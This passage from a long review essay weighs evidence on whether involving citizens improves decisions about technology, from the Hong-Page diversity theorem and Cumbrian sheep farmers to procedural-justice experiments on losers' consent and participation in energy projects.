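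*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) sets out the theorem's assumptions with a small example that shows how this can happen. A problem has four possible solutions, A to D, and D is the best. Each of three solvers can improve some solutions but not others.

| Start (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.25) | moves to B | stuck | moves to B |
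| B (0.50) | stuck | moves to C | stuck |
| C (0.75) | moves to D | stuck | stuck |
| D (1.00) | stays | stays | stays |

Solver 1 is the best individual. Her final value averages 0.75 over the four starting points, while the other two solvers each average about 0.69. But if she starts at A, she stops at B, and so would a team of her exact copies. If solver 2 joins her, he can move the work from B to C, and she can then finish it.

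The political theorist Hélène Landemore made this theorem central to her defence of democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that it is better to include everyone, or a random sample where a discussion among everyone is impossible, because nobody knows in advance which perspective a political problem will require and a larger group contains more perspectives. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which no juror could have discredited the prosecution's case alone. One juror, who grew up in a slum, knows how people hold a switchblade, and another notices the marks that glasses have left on a witness's nose.

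The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. In her example, each of six different solvers sometimes fails alone, but all six together always succeed. A first team, picked by rolling a die fifty times, will almost certainly contain all six solvers and so always succeed. A second team consists of the best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls, who will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that fifty copies do exactly what one does, so this team sometimes fails. The "diverse" team wins because it contains everybody, including the best solver. An employer choosing among real applicants can't hire fifty copies of one of them, and the theorem does not cover a team that contains only part of the original pool.

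Hong and Page also ran a simulation that does not need such large numbers. They placed random values on 2,000 points, and each solver searched for the highest value by trying three step lengths between 1 and 20. A team of ten solvers picked at random did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but the teams she made as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have used in algorithms for decades.

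Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the measure was at fault, because it treats the step lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. If one instead counts the different steps a team has among its members, Singer argued, diversity does explain the result. This seems a fair defence of the simulation, but it does not defend the theorem. The simulation also covers an unusual kind of problem, in which values are random and a good solution gives no clue to where a better one is. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* lists a sufficiently rugged landscape of this sort among the conditions under which random teams search more widely than experts. On smoother problems, where experience with one solution helps in finding the next, teams of the best performers can do better.

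Another difficulty with Landemore's political use of the theorem, Romaniega points out, is that the theorem assumes that all solvers rank the possible solutions in the same way, that there is one best solution, and that no solver ever makes things worse. Under these assumptions, a random group always reaches the best answer unanimously. No parliament or citizens' assembly behaves like this. People who disagree about nuclear power often disagree about what would count as an improvement.

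A much weaker claim remains, that a newcomer helps if she can make progress where the others are stuck. Hardly anyone would deny this, but whether a particular citizen can do it depends on the problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research usually found diversity more important for estimating quantities, and ability more important for hard technical or mathematical problems. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence about when. Finding out whether lay people can improve decisions about technology requires looking at what they have actually done.

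### Questions of fact and questions of value

Both theorems assume that a correct answer exists, which is only partly true of decisions about technology. An engineer can estimate that a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance per year of a serious accident. Her training makes her no better qualified than a bus driver to judge whether that chance is acceptable, or whether it would be better to accept higher electricity prices or more smoke from coal. A natural proposal, which people now also make for AI, is to let experts answer the factual questions and let citizens decide what to do about the answers.

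Separating facts from values answers much of the objection that citizens lack technical competence, because they do not need to vote on factual questions such as whether concrete will crack. The harder problem is that the two are not so easy to separate in practice, for at least two reasons.

Some questions sound scientific, but science cannot answer them. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had directed a nuclear laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" in 1972. He calculated that an experiment to detect a half-percent rise in mutations from a very small dose of radiation would need about eight billion mice. A regulator still has to set a limit for such doses, and choosing what to assume without the data is partly a decision about how cautious to be.

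The other reason is that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Heather Douglas has analysed a case in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some of the tissue was ambiguous. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer makes unnecessary regulation more likely, while not counting them makes it more likely that people will be poisoned, and examining the tissue cannot settle which mistake is worse.

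Douglas's proposal to let citizens help direct scientific studies fits this case well. Citizens could choose which mistake to risk without having to vote on the number of tumours, and the pathologists could apply that preference to the slides. The scientists would first have to explain where they rely on judgment. Risk assessors have slowly moved toward this view. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, reports that early guidance on risk assessment tried to insulate scientific analysis from the values of non-scientists. By 1996 the Council was recommending broad participation, especially when officials decide what problem to study.

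### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In early May 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists expected the contamination in sheep to fall quickly. In June, ministers restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the restrictions would last three weeks. The government lifted the last of them in 2012.

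The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb much of it. The soils on the Cumbrian hills are acidic and peaty, so the caesium stayed available to roots, and sheep kept taking it in when they ate the grass.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers in the area and published his best-known account, *Misunderstood Misunderstanding*, in 1992. The farmers told him about mistakes that concerned farming rather than radiation. Officials suggested keeping lambs in the valleys, where the grass was cleaner, but the farmers knew that the valleys had too little grass and that they would need it later in the year. Another adviser suggested feeding the sheep straw, which hill sheep will not eat. To test whether a clay mineral would absorb the caesium, scientists spread it on the ground and fenced sheep into the treated plots. The farmers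 warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition in a pen and spoil the results. Wynne reports that the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

Some farmers also suspected that part of the contamination was older than Chernobyl and came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted they could distinguish Chernobyl's caesium from older deposits. Later measurements indicated that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from earlier sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

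Wynne's case is good evidence that experts can lack knowledge needed for a decision and that local people may have it. It is weaker evidence for the competence of citizens in general. Scientists, not the farmers, eventually worked out the soil chemistry, and the farmers' knowledge of sheep came from a lifetime of practice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were experts without formal credentials. By that argument, the government should have consulted hill farmers about hill farming, and a random sample of Londoners would have added nothing. I think that is right about feeding sheep, but Londoners who ate the lamb also had a stake in deciding whether to trust officials who had already been wrong and how much risk to accept in their food.

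### The Cambridge board

A 1976 dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better test of ordinary citizens because none of the people who judged it worked in the field. Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another. Some scientists, including Harvard faculty, feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease, while others thought the danger was imaginary. After two crowded public hearings, the city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed a board of residents to advise on whether to allow them.

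The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had eight members. Its chairman ran a heating-oil business, and the others included a nurse who was also a nun, a physician, a structural engineer, a social worker and a community activist. They worked for more than a hundred hours over several months. They heard scientists from both sides, visited laboratories, and held a debate in which the two sides questioned each other.

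In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the federal safety guidelines, with several additions. It wanted laboratories to train their staff, monitor whether experimental organisms survived outside their containers, and put a community representative on their safety committees. It also proposed a city committee to oversee the work. The following month the council turned the recommendations into an ordinance, the first local law of its kind in the United States.

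The board accepted that biologists disagreed about the bacteria and, without deciding who was right, asked what precautions would make the remaining risk tolerable to people who lived nearby. Lay people can do this, and the board's unanimous report is hard to reconcile with the view that they would either panic or defer to Harvard. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so the ordinance at least did not drive them away.

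The case has limits as evidence. The city manager chose the members, and the physician, engineer and science policy academic among them were not typical residents. No serious accident followed, but none followed in cities without such a board either, and the federal government relaxed its own guidelines within a few years as scientists became less worried. The board's extra precautions were inexpensive and reasonable given what anyone knew in 1977, though a critic could say they were unnecessary.

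### Learning and polarisation

Deliberative polls give more systematic evidence about learning because participants fill out questionnaires before and after deliberating. In the first one, held in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in western Europe rose from about 50 to 80 percent, and the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls with their customers. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent.

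These figures show that people learn and are willing to change their minds, but not that their new opinions are better, since a slanted briefing could also produce large changes. Two findings that the National Academies reviewed make this less likely as a general explanation. People who learned the most also changed their opinions the most, and opinion changes were unrelated to social status, so participants were apparently not just deferring to the better-off people at their table.

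The reviewers also found that deliberation made people's preferences easier to combine. Suppose three voters must choose between burying nuclear waste (B), storing it on the surface (S) and shipping it abroad (A). If the first ranks them B, S, A, the second S, A, B and the third A, B, S, then one majority prefers B to S, another prefers S to A, and a third prefers A to B. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. This cannot happen if everyone places the options along the same line, say from most to least permanent, and prefers options closer to their favourite. After deliberation, more participants ranked options this way, though they still disagreed about which was best.

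The National Academies also describe a smaller experiment by Dietz, Stern and Dan. Some people answered a survey about paying for trees to offset carbon emissions, and others answered it after a structured group discussion. Those who had the discussion considered more issues, and their prior attitudes influenced their answers less. The discussion did not change the average amount people were willing to pay. So even a short discussion can improve how people think about a question without pushing them to a different answer.

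Discussion can also make people worse judges. For example, members of a like-minded group tend to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they started with, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarization. They mostly hear arguments for their own side, and they want the others to think well of them. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this with about sixty people in Colorado, in small groups from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing an international climate treaty, the Boulder groups supported it more strongly, the Colorado Springs groups opposed it more strongly, and differences of opinion within each group shrank.

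The organisers of deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people with different views at each table, training moderators, giving everyone balanced briefings and collecting opinions in private. These precautions seem to help but don't eliminate the problem. The National Academies report that groups in deliberative polls were as likely to become more polarised as less. Sunstein's result is therefore a strong argument against discussion among people who already agree, such as the self-selected crowd at a public hearing, and a weaker one against a mixed panel. It also applies to experts. A committee of nuclear engineers who all favour a design may talk one another into more confidence than the evidence supports.

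### Comparisons across many decisions

Well-documented cases like Cambridge may be exceptional, so several researchers have compared large numbers of decisions. The National Academies concluded from this work that participation improves environmental decisions on average but can make a particular decision worse. They found no general trade-off between quality and legitimacy. Beierle and Cayford coded 239 American cases and found that processes that did well on one measure of success usually did well on the others, with a median correlation of 0.46.

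Beierle and Cayford found that more intensive processes were more successful. They rated over 90 percent of negotiations and mediations as highly successful, compared with fewer than a quarter of public meetings and hearings. But they warned that these intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving out awkward participants or issues.

In much of this research, the participants themselves judged the quality of the decision, which is a weakness. Laura Langbein compared eight regulations that the US Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with interested parties and six that it had written in the conventional way. The 152 participants she surveyed rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But people who enjoyed a process may think well of its science, and the negotiated rules led to just as many lawsuits. Similarly,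 participants in a federal programme for managing estuaries rated their policies as more effective than people elsewhere rated theirs, yet they did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The National Academies also note that researchers who study participation may favour it.

For an analysis published in 2023, Jens Newig's research group at Leuphana University in Germany collected published case studies of 305 environmental decisions in Western democracies, such as plans, permits and agreements. Three researchers independently read the material on each case and scored it on numerical scales, and the group averaged their scores rather than relying on participants' ratings (Rose, Newig and Jager, 2025, *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*). They judged each decision by how much it would improve the environment compared with business as usual, from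 −4 for the worst possible result to 4 for the best. For example, a plan to restore part of a London river that engineers had confined to a concrete channel received 2.6.

The group then tested three features of the process: how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how far participants could shape the decision, and which interests were represented. All three made a difference, but the power to shape the decision was the most consistent predictor of strong environmental provisions. Intensive communication predicted better protection of nature but not of human health. Participants' own attitudes to the environment also mattered a great deal, as would be expected, since people who want a river cleaned up tend to use their influence for that purpose.

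Participation and stricter rules could also go together because green-minded agencies favor both. In an earlier analysis of nearly the same cases, *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues found that most of the correlations between participation and results largely disappeared once they took the agency's own goals into account. The effects of giving participants influence and of sophisticated forms of communication, such as deliberation, remained. This makes the finding about power more credible, though an agency may also hand over power mainly when it expects to like the result.

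The reason for the effect is less clear. If participation works by bringing in knowledge that officials lack, as it might have in Cumbria, then decisions should be better where people learned more. Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, using the same database and three measures of learning, including whether new knowledge was used in the decision. None of the measures significantly predicted better environmental results once the analysis included features of the process and its context. Learning tends to occur in processes that also have those features, so their effects may be hard to separate statistically, but the result does not support the usual explanation.

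Results also differ with the kind of problem. Rose and colleagues found that for problems lasting decades, such as nuclear waste, the quality of deliberation was the feature of the process most strongly associated with results. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in quality was associated with a rise of about half a point on the scale from −4 to 4. For short-term problems, the effect was less than half as large, and whether environmental or business interests took part mattered more. This is encouraging for those who worry that citizens care only about the present.

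The method has limits that careful coding cannot remove. The researchers could only use cases that somebody had found interesting enough to write up. They scored decisions as written, without knowing whether anyone carried them out. A stricter environmental rule is not always better, since it may cost more than it is worth. Most of the cases also involved organised groups and predate the recent wave of citizens' assemblies, so they provide little evidence about people chosen by lot.

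The most relevant evidence on untrained citizens is mixed. Rose and colleagues found that the presence of unorganised citizens, as opposed to businesses or environmental groups, made no significant difference to the environmental standard of a decision. This counts against both the fear that citizens make decisions worse and the hope that their mere presence improves them. However, Jager and colleagues found that citizens improved the provisions that protect human health, and that their presence had a positive effect in some groups of cases, including disputes over where to put an unwelcome facility.

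## Do people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if citizens took part in it?

Even a good decision will disappoint some people. If a town votes 60 to 40 for a nuclear waste store, the 40 percent still have to live near it, and whether it can be built may depend on how they respond. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result losers' consent. Officials who care little about the moral case for participation often hope that citizens will give this consent more readily if they take part. These officials can cite about fifty years of supporting psychological research, although much of it studied courtrooms and workplaces rather than public policy.

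### Why a say might matter even to losers

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged disputes between students and had a third party settle them. In some versions each side's lawyer presented the evidence, as in an American trial, and in others the third party ran the investigation. Students generally thought the first procedure was fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people can do without control over a decision if they have enough control over what the decision-maker hears.

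E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed this into a broader theory in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). According to the theory, the fairer people think the process behind an authority's decision was, the more readily they accept the decision. The theory gives most attention to voice, the chance to state one's opinion to whoever decides.

Voice might make a procedure seem fair because it lets people influence the decision in their favour, or because being listened to shows them that the authority respects them as members of the community whose opinions count. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, describes an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley that separates the two explanations. Some participants could give their opinion before the authority decided, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest.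 But those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change the decision, still judged it fairer than those who never spoke did. Influence can't explain this second difference, so respect probably matters too.

If respect is enough, a consultation could calm people without changing the decision, as long as they believed someone had listened. Peter Esaiasson, a Swedish political scientist, and his colleagues found some support for this in a survey experiment and a case study. Politicians who listened and explained themselves gained more acceptance for a policy than politicians who simply followed majority opinion. But people who disliked the policy found it hard to believe the politicians had really listened. Drawing on research into procedures, the psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that people's fondness for fair ones leaves them open to manipulation.

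The theory predicts that people will accept a decision that goes against them more readily if they had a say in it. This prediction is easily confused with two stronger claims, that having a say makes losers as content as winners and that people care more about how a decision is made than about what is decided. More than one experiment has supported the prediction and refuted both stronger claims.

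### Villages that voted

The most impressive field experiment took place in Indonesia, where a government programme pays for small works such as roads, bridges and water supplies. Each village puts forward two proposals, one from the whole village and one from its women, and normally chooses them at meetings. Out of a population of 2,200, about 48 people attend on average, and most are officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. Olken (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 48 villages either to keep these meetings or to hold a ballot of all adults. Hamlets nominated the candidate projects in the same way in both groups. An average of 807 people voted, more than 60 percent of those eligible.

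The ballots did not change the types of project that villages chose as their general proposal. But people in the villages that voted were 21 percentage points more likely to say that the chosen project matched their wishes and 18 points more likely to expect to benefit from it. Overall satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. People were also 18 points more likely to say that they would contribute to the construction, mostly with their labour, although slightly fewer offered money. Women became more satisfied with the women's project, but men, who had no vote on it, did not, which suggests that taking part itself caused the change.

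These effects are large, but they do not quite test losers' consent, because Olken surveyed five households in each village and reported the satisfaction of villagers in general, not of those whose favourite project lost. The decisions also differed, as the ballots shifted the general projects towards smaller and more central hamlets. Almost everyone he interviewed said they would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite project too far away to use.

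People who lost a vote in these villages could also expect to win another time. One village head persuaded the people of Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district government later for a road for Hamlet Four. Neighbours who deal with each other for decades can make such bargains. A community that loses a dispute over a waste store may never face another one, so it can't expect to win next time.

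### Winning matters more

In 2019, Esaiasson and his colleagues published the largest set of experiments on the question, 28 in total, all in Sweden. Most were vignettes, in which people read a short description of an imaginary decision. For example, travellers at Gothenburg's central station read that their municipality might ban religious symbols in schools. They gave their own opinion, then read that either citizens in a referendum or expert officials had decided for or against the ban. Other experiments used real money. The researchers gave each high-school class the equivalent of about $290 to spend on a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders, and randomly varied how the class would decide.

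Afterwards, everyone rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The researchers converted the seven-point answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Among 312 of the travellers, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 compared with a decision by officials. But a one-unit rise in perceived fairness went with a rise in acceptance of only 0.378, so the effect on acceptance was much smaller:

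Effect of the referendum: 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.097

Effect of getting the preferred outcome: 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.397

The referendum's direct effect on acceptance, apart from its effect through perceived fairness, was small, at 0.011. Winning directly increased people's willingness to accept the decision by 0.323 and increased their sense that the process was fair by 0.196. On the original seven-point scale, the referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points and winning raised it by about 2.4.

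The other experiments show the same pattern. Fifteen of them compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. On a simple average, the estimated effect on acceptance was about 0.06 for a direct vote and 0.34 for getting one's way, so the researchers understate their results when they describe the outcome's effect as about twice as strong as the procedure's. The vote significantly raised acceptance in only six of the fifteen. When an expert decided for a class, letting the pupils discuss the options first made the process seem fairer but hardly affected acceptance.

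Blatant unfairness did reduce acceptance. In one classroom experiment, the researchers sometimes intervened on behalf of the losing option and made the pupils vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher among pupils whose first vote stood, but getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by almost twice as much.

Arnesen, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017), reached a similar conclusion from two survey experiments with the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference.

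The Swedish results suggest one possible exception that is relevant to technology. A referendum on religious symbols raised acceptance by an average of 0.12 across four groups of people, compared with a decision by expert officials. In four similar experiments about confiscating pupils' phones or spending the class's money, the average effect was almost exactly zero. People may be content to let officials settle minor matters but resent it on questions of principle. Similarly, in an online experiment in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, acceptance did not generally depend on the decision-making method, but voters wanted more direct control when their core interests were at stake.

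### Fairer than what?

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers have been judging participation by the wrong standard. Critics observe that losers are unhappier than winners even after a referendum, and conclude that participation has failed. They are comparing participation with an ideal in which citizens care only about procedure. A government choosing how to decide something needs to compare losers after a participatory process with losers after an ordinary decision by elected representatives.

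They pooled twelve experiments, with 5,352 people in total. Nine came from Esaiasson's group. The other three were new and used short cartoon films about an imaginary decision in the viewer's Dutch municipality, such as whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian asylum seekers. In one version the council decided, and in the other, forty residents chosen by lot met for a day and the council did what the majority of them wanted. People rated the participatory process as fairer in all twelve experiments, although in one, with 222 teachers and other school staff, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people in the three Dutch experiments who did not get the decision they wanted, the citizen forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09, 0.19 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

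The largest Swedish experiment shows how both sides can be right. A representative sample of 1,001 adults read that either their municipal council or a local referendum had decided whether to ban begging. The table uses estimates from the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* and gives perceived fairness relative to people who lost when the council decided.

| | Council decided | Referendum decided |
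|---|---|---|
| Respondent lost | 0 (baseline) | +0.20 |
| Respondent won | +0.33 | +0.39 |

Losers judged the referendum a good deal fairer than the council's decision (top row). Winners still judged the referendum fairer than losers did (right-hand column), but the gap was 0.19, compared with 0.33 for the council's decision, because the referendum raised losers' ratings more than winners'. The other experiments showed no clear narrowing of the gap.

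The choice of comparison does not resolve the whole disagreement, because Werner and Marien measured how fair people thought the process was, while Esaiasson's group was mainly interested in whether people accepted the decision. Averaged over the twelve experiments, a participatory process raised perceived fairness by about 0.17, nearly as much as winning did (about 0.21). But the same 1,001 Swedes who thought a referendum on begging was fairer were only 0.024 more willing to accept its result, a statistically insignificant difference, while getting the result they wanted raised acceptance by 0.416.

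In an earlier Swedish classroom experiment, Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam also found that pupils who voted directly regarded decisions as more legitimate. This need not conflict with the later results, because people can believe that the right body decided in the right way and still be angry about what it decided. There is good evidence that involving citizens helps a government to be seen as fair, but rather little that it leads opponents to drop their opposition.

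The calculation also assumes that judging a process fair leads people to accept the decision. But people may also judge a process fairer because they have already accepted the decision. If so, the true effect of perceived fairness on acceptance is even smaller.

### A referendum in Mechelen

A 2015 referendum in the Belgian city of Mechelen let researchers study how people reacted to a real decision, rather than to the hypothetical ones in vignettes. The city wanted to reduce through traffic in the Nekkerspoel neighbourhood, and some residents feared its plan would make it harder for them to get around. After fierce protests, the city let the opponents draft an alternative, which was closer to the existing arrangement. It then put both plans to a vote and promised to carry out whichever won. About 2,000 of the 7,700 eligible residents voted, and 63 percent of voters chose the opponents' plan.

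Marien and Kern (2017), in *The Winner Takes It All*, surveyed residents by post before and after the referendum. They also surveyed a similar neighbourhood in the same city that had no referendum, to account for changes that were happening anyway. In all, 1,049 people answered both times. Trust in the mayor and council rose by 0.55 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among voters, by 0.11 among residents who did not vote, and by 0.18 in the other neighbourhood.

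The gain came mostly from the winners. Their rating of how democratically the city was governed rose about 1.1 points more than non-voters' rating did, and their trust in local politicians rose about 0.5 points more. Losers did not change significantly on any measure. Neither perceived fairness nor a feeling of influence accounted for the gains, whereas under procedural fairness theory, people who thought the referendum fair should have gained the most trust.

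The survey included only about 94 losers, too few to conclude that participation did nothing for them. Their trust rose by 0.36 points more than that of non-voters, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Marien and Kern point out that losers might have been worse off without the referendum. They cite a Swedish study in which opponents of a contested decision by elected representatives lost confidence in the political system and did not regain it. Compared with that outcome, a referendum that leaves losers' trust unchanged may count as a success, though the comparison is between different countries and different disputes.

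Brummel (2020), however, found in *'You Can't Always Get What You Want'* that after nearly every referendum studied, people on the losing side became less supportive of using referendums. There was very little evidence that winners became more supportive. People can keep trusting their mayor and still oppose holding another referendum.

In the Mechelen case, trust in the city's politicians rose after they let residents reject their plan. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that participation will help a project through, because a developer who held a similar vote might improve relations with the neighbours but lose the project.

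### When people have no opinion yet

Most of the experiments so far concerned subjects on which people already had views. Terwel studied carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and buries it. Most of the public in the Netherlands, where the study took place, knew little about it at the time. Ordinary people were also unlikely to take part in decisions about it, so Terwel asked whether they cared if environmental groups and industry had a say.

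In the first experiment, 40 students at Leiden University read a short text about the technology and then learned that a board would advise the government on it. Half read that the board had heard both environmental organisations and industry, and half that it had heard neither. The first group trusted the board more and was more willing to accept its advice (5.62 versus 4.61 on a seven-point scale). Whether the board recommended or opposed the technology made no difference, and taking the students' own opinions into account did not change the result.

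A second experiment, with 80 students, tested whether people simply like to see environmentalists included. Acceptance was 5.54 when the board had heard both sides, 4.59 when it had heard only the environmentalists, and 4.54 when it had heard only industry. Acceptance was therefore almost the same whichever side was heard alone, even though environmentalists were trusted more. In the published version of this research, Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) conclude that even-handed procedures work by making the decision-maker seem more trustworthy, and that people who cannot judge a technology themselves rely on that trust.

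The samples are small, but the results differ strikingly from those in Sweden. Procedure mattered to these students even though getting their way apparently did not, probably because they had formed their opinions a few minutes earlier and had little attachment to them. When people care more about the outcome, procedure seems to matter little. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that perceived fairness has little effect on people who feel a strong moral conviction about the outcome. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist varied whether the public had a voice in expert decisions in Switzerland and the United States, and found that this made no difference when the issue was important to people.

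This seems at odds with the German result, in which voters wanted more control over the matters they cared about most. But Earle and Siegrist offered the public only a chance to be heard, while the German researchers also considered direct decisions by voters. Consultation may be enough to win acceptance for a technology that few people know about, but nearly useless once a community has divided over it. If so, officials tend to consult the public too late, at about the time protests start.

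### Hearing from the other side

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent more directly by showing every participant a simulated result that went against their vote. They recruited 181 Americans through a website for paid research participants and asked them to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants.

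The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to first spend 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. In a separate random assignment, about half could explore a display of other interviewees before seeing the result. The display placed each interviewee along a line from opposition to support. Participants had to open three profiles, one from each part of the line, and listened to recordings in which people described experiences that bore on the proposal.

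Seeing the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by a similar amount. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34 standard deviations, and this effect was less certain (p = 0.06). The display had no significant effect on support for the policies themselves. One participant said that knowing someone's background helped explain that person's opinion, "but I still disagree". People can apparently come to understand an opposing view, and trust the process more, without moving towards agreement.

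The interview was less effective, even though it let people speak directly. It made them feel more heard but did not significantly increase their trust. It also seems to have weakened the display's effect on trust, which was an estimated 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not given an interview but only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees reacted worse to losing because they had invested more in the process. If so, inviting people to speak can raise their expectations as well as their goodwill, which matters a great deal when an organiser does not intend to act on what they say.

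The experiment also shows that people's trust in a process can rise when the process does not deserve it. The researchers staged the vote. They chose which profiles each person saw so that the crowd would appear to lean the other way, then announced a result they had fixed in advance. One participant who never saw the display correctly suspected that the process was "rigged". Those who saw the display trusted the same process more. The deception was a reasonable way to study losing, but a government or company could use the same display to make an arbitrary decision look like the will of the people, which was MacCoun's worry.

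### Do people want to take part at all?

Arnesen sees his finding that influence hardly matters as support for the thesis of John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's *Stealth Democracy* (2002). Drawing on a national survey and focus groups, they argued that most Americans have no firm opinion on most policies, dislike political argument, and would gladly leave decisions to others they trusted not to be self-serving. Government could then go unnoticed, like a stealth aircraft. They thought people who call for more participation mostly want to take power away from selfish politicians and have little wish to use it themselves. In the survey, 86 percent agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, and nearly a third thought government would run better if unelected experts made the decisions.

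Michael Neblo and his colleagues replied in 2010, in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, that people give such answers because they are disgusted with current politics, not because they reject every form of participation. They asked one national sample whether they would be willing to discuss policy, and invited another to an online session with their own member of Congress. Far more people were willing than the stealth thesis would suggest. The keenest were often those least involved in party politics, including young people and people on low incomes. If they simply disliked politics, they should have been the first to decline.

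An hour with a member of Congress is an unusually attractive invitation, though, and the other studies suggest that participation depends a lot on how much time and effort it takes. In Olken's villages, a meeting took about three hours and attracted 48 people, while voting took about ten minutes and attracted 807. In Mechelen, 57 percent of the residents who answered the survey thought a new traffic plan would strongly affect their daily travel, but only 26 percent of those eligible voted. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse seem right that most people will not give up much time even for a decision about their own street.

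People may still want somebody like them to take part in a decision, even if they don't want to take part themselves. In Werner and Marien's three Dutch experiments, viewers thought a decision was fairer when forty residents had made it, although the viewers were not among the forty. A citizens' assembly offers roughly this kind of participation. People may also value being able to intervene if something goes badly wrong, even if they never do. Arnesen's result is compatible with both possibilities, since a person may want influence over a decision and still be furious when it goes the other way.

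### From class parties to reactors

In real disputes, governments choose when to involve the public, and may do so when trust is already high or a fight has already started. In vignette studies, researchers assign the procedure at random, so differences in people's answers must come from the procedure. These studies are therefore good evidence that people regard referendums and citizen forums as fairer ways to decide, at least in Sweden and the Netherlands.

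These vignette experiments are poor evidence of how much participation would matter in a dispute over a reactor. Someone who reads that "citizens in a referendum" made a decision has not attended a meeting, questioned an engineer or lost an argument with a neighbour. Taking part for months might have a stronger effect than reading one sentence about it, or it might leave people more bitter when they lose. Respondents also give up nothing by ticking "5" for willingness to accept a begging ban, whereas accepting a waste store may mean worrying about their well and the price of their house.

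The decisions in the field experiments were real, but small and mostly pleasant. The pupils were dividing a gift, and the Indonesian villagers were choosing among improvements that nearly all of them could use. None of them risked serious harm by losing. Acceptance of a major technology must also last for decades, through accidents, changes of owner and new scientific findings, while these researchers measured it within minutes or, at most, a few months. Fair procedures might build trust in an authority slowly, over many decisions, as Esaiasson's group acknowledges, and their experiments could not have detected this. Nearly all of these studies also relied on what people said. Finding out whether participation reduces lawsuits and protests requires evidence from actual projects, and wind farms have provided much of it.

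The experiments could also understate how much participation can increase acceptance. The Swedish and Dutch studies usually compared it with decisions by an elected council or a public agency, which many people already consider a legitimate decision-maker. Companies make many decisions about new technologies, though nobody elected them and they need not explain themselves. None of these experiments tested how people react to an unwelcome decision that a company makes alone.

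## Does participation raise support for energy projects and reduce local opposition?

Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from wind and solar farms because there are so many of them. Germany had 25,633 onshore wind turbines and 9,572 ground-mounted solar installations at the end of 2023, according to *BePart*, a study for the German economics ministry (Mey, Ebersbach and colleagues, 2025), whereas a country may choose a site for its nuclear waste once in a century. The installations are much alike, but their neighbours may get anything from a leaflet to a share of the profits. Renewable energy also takes up far more land than conventional power stations, so more people live near it and might object.

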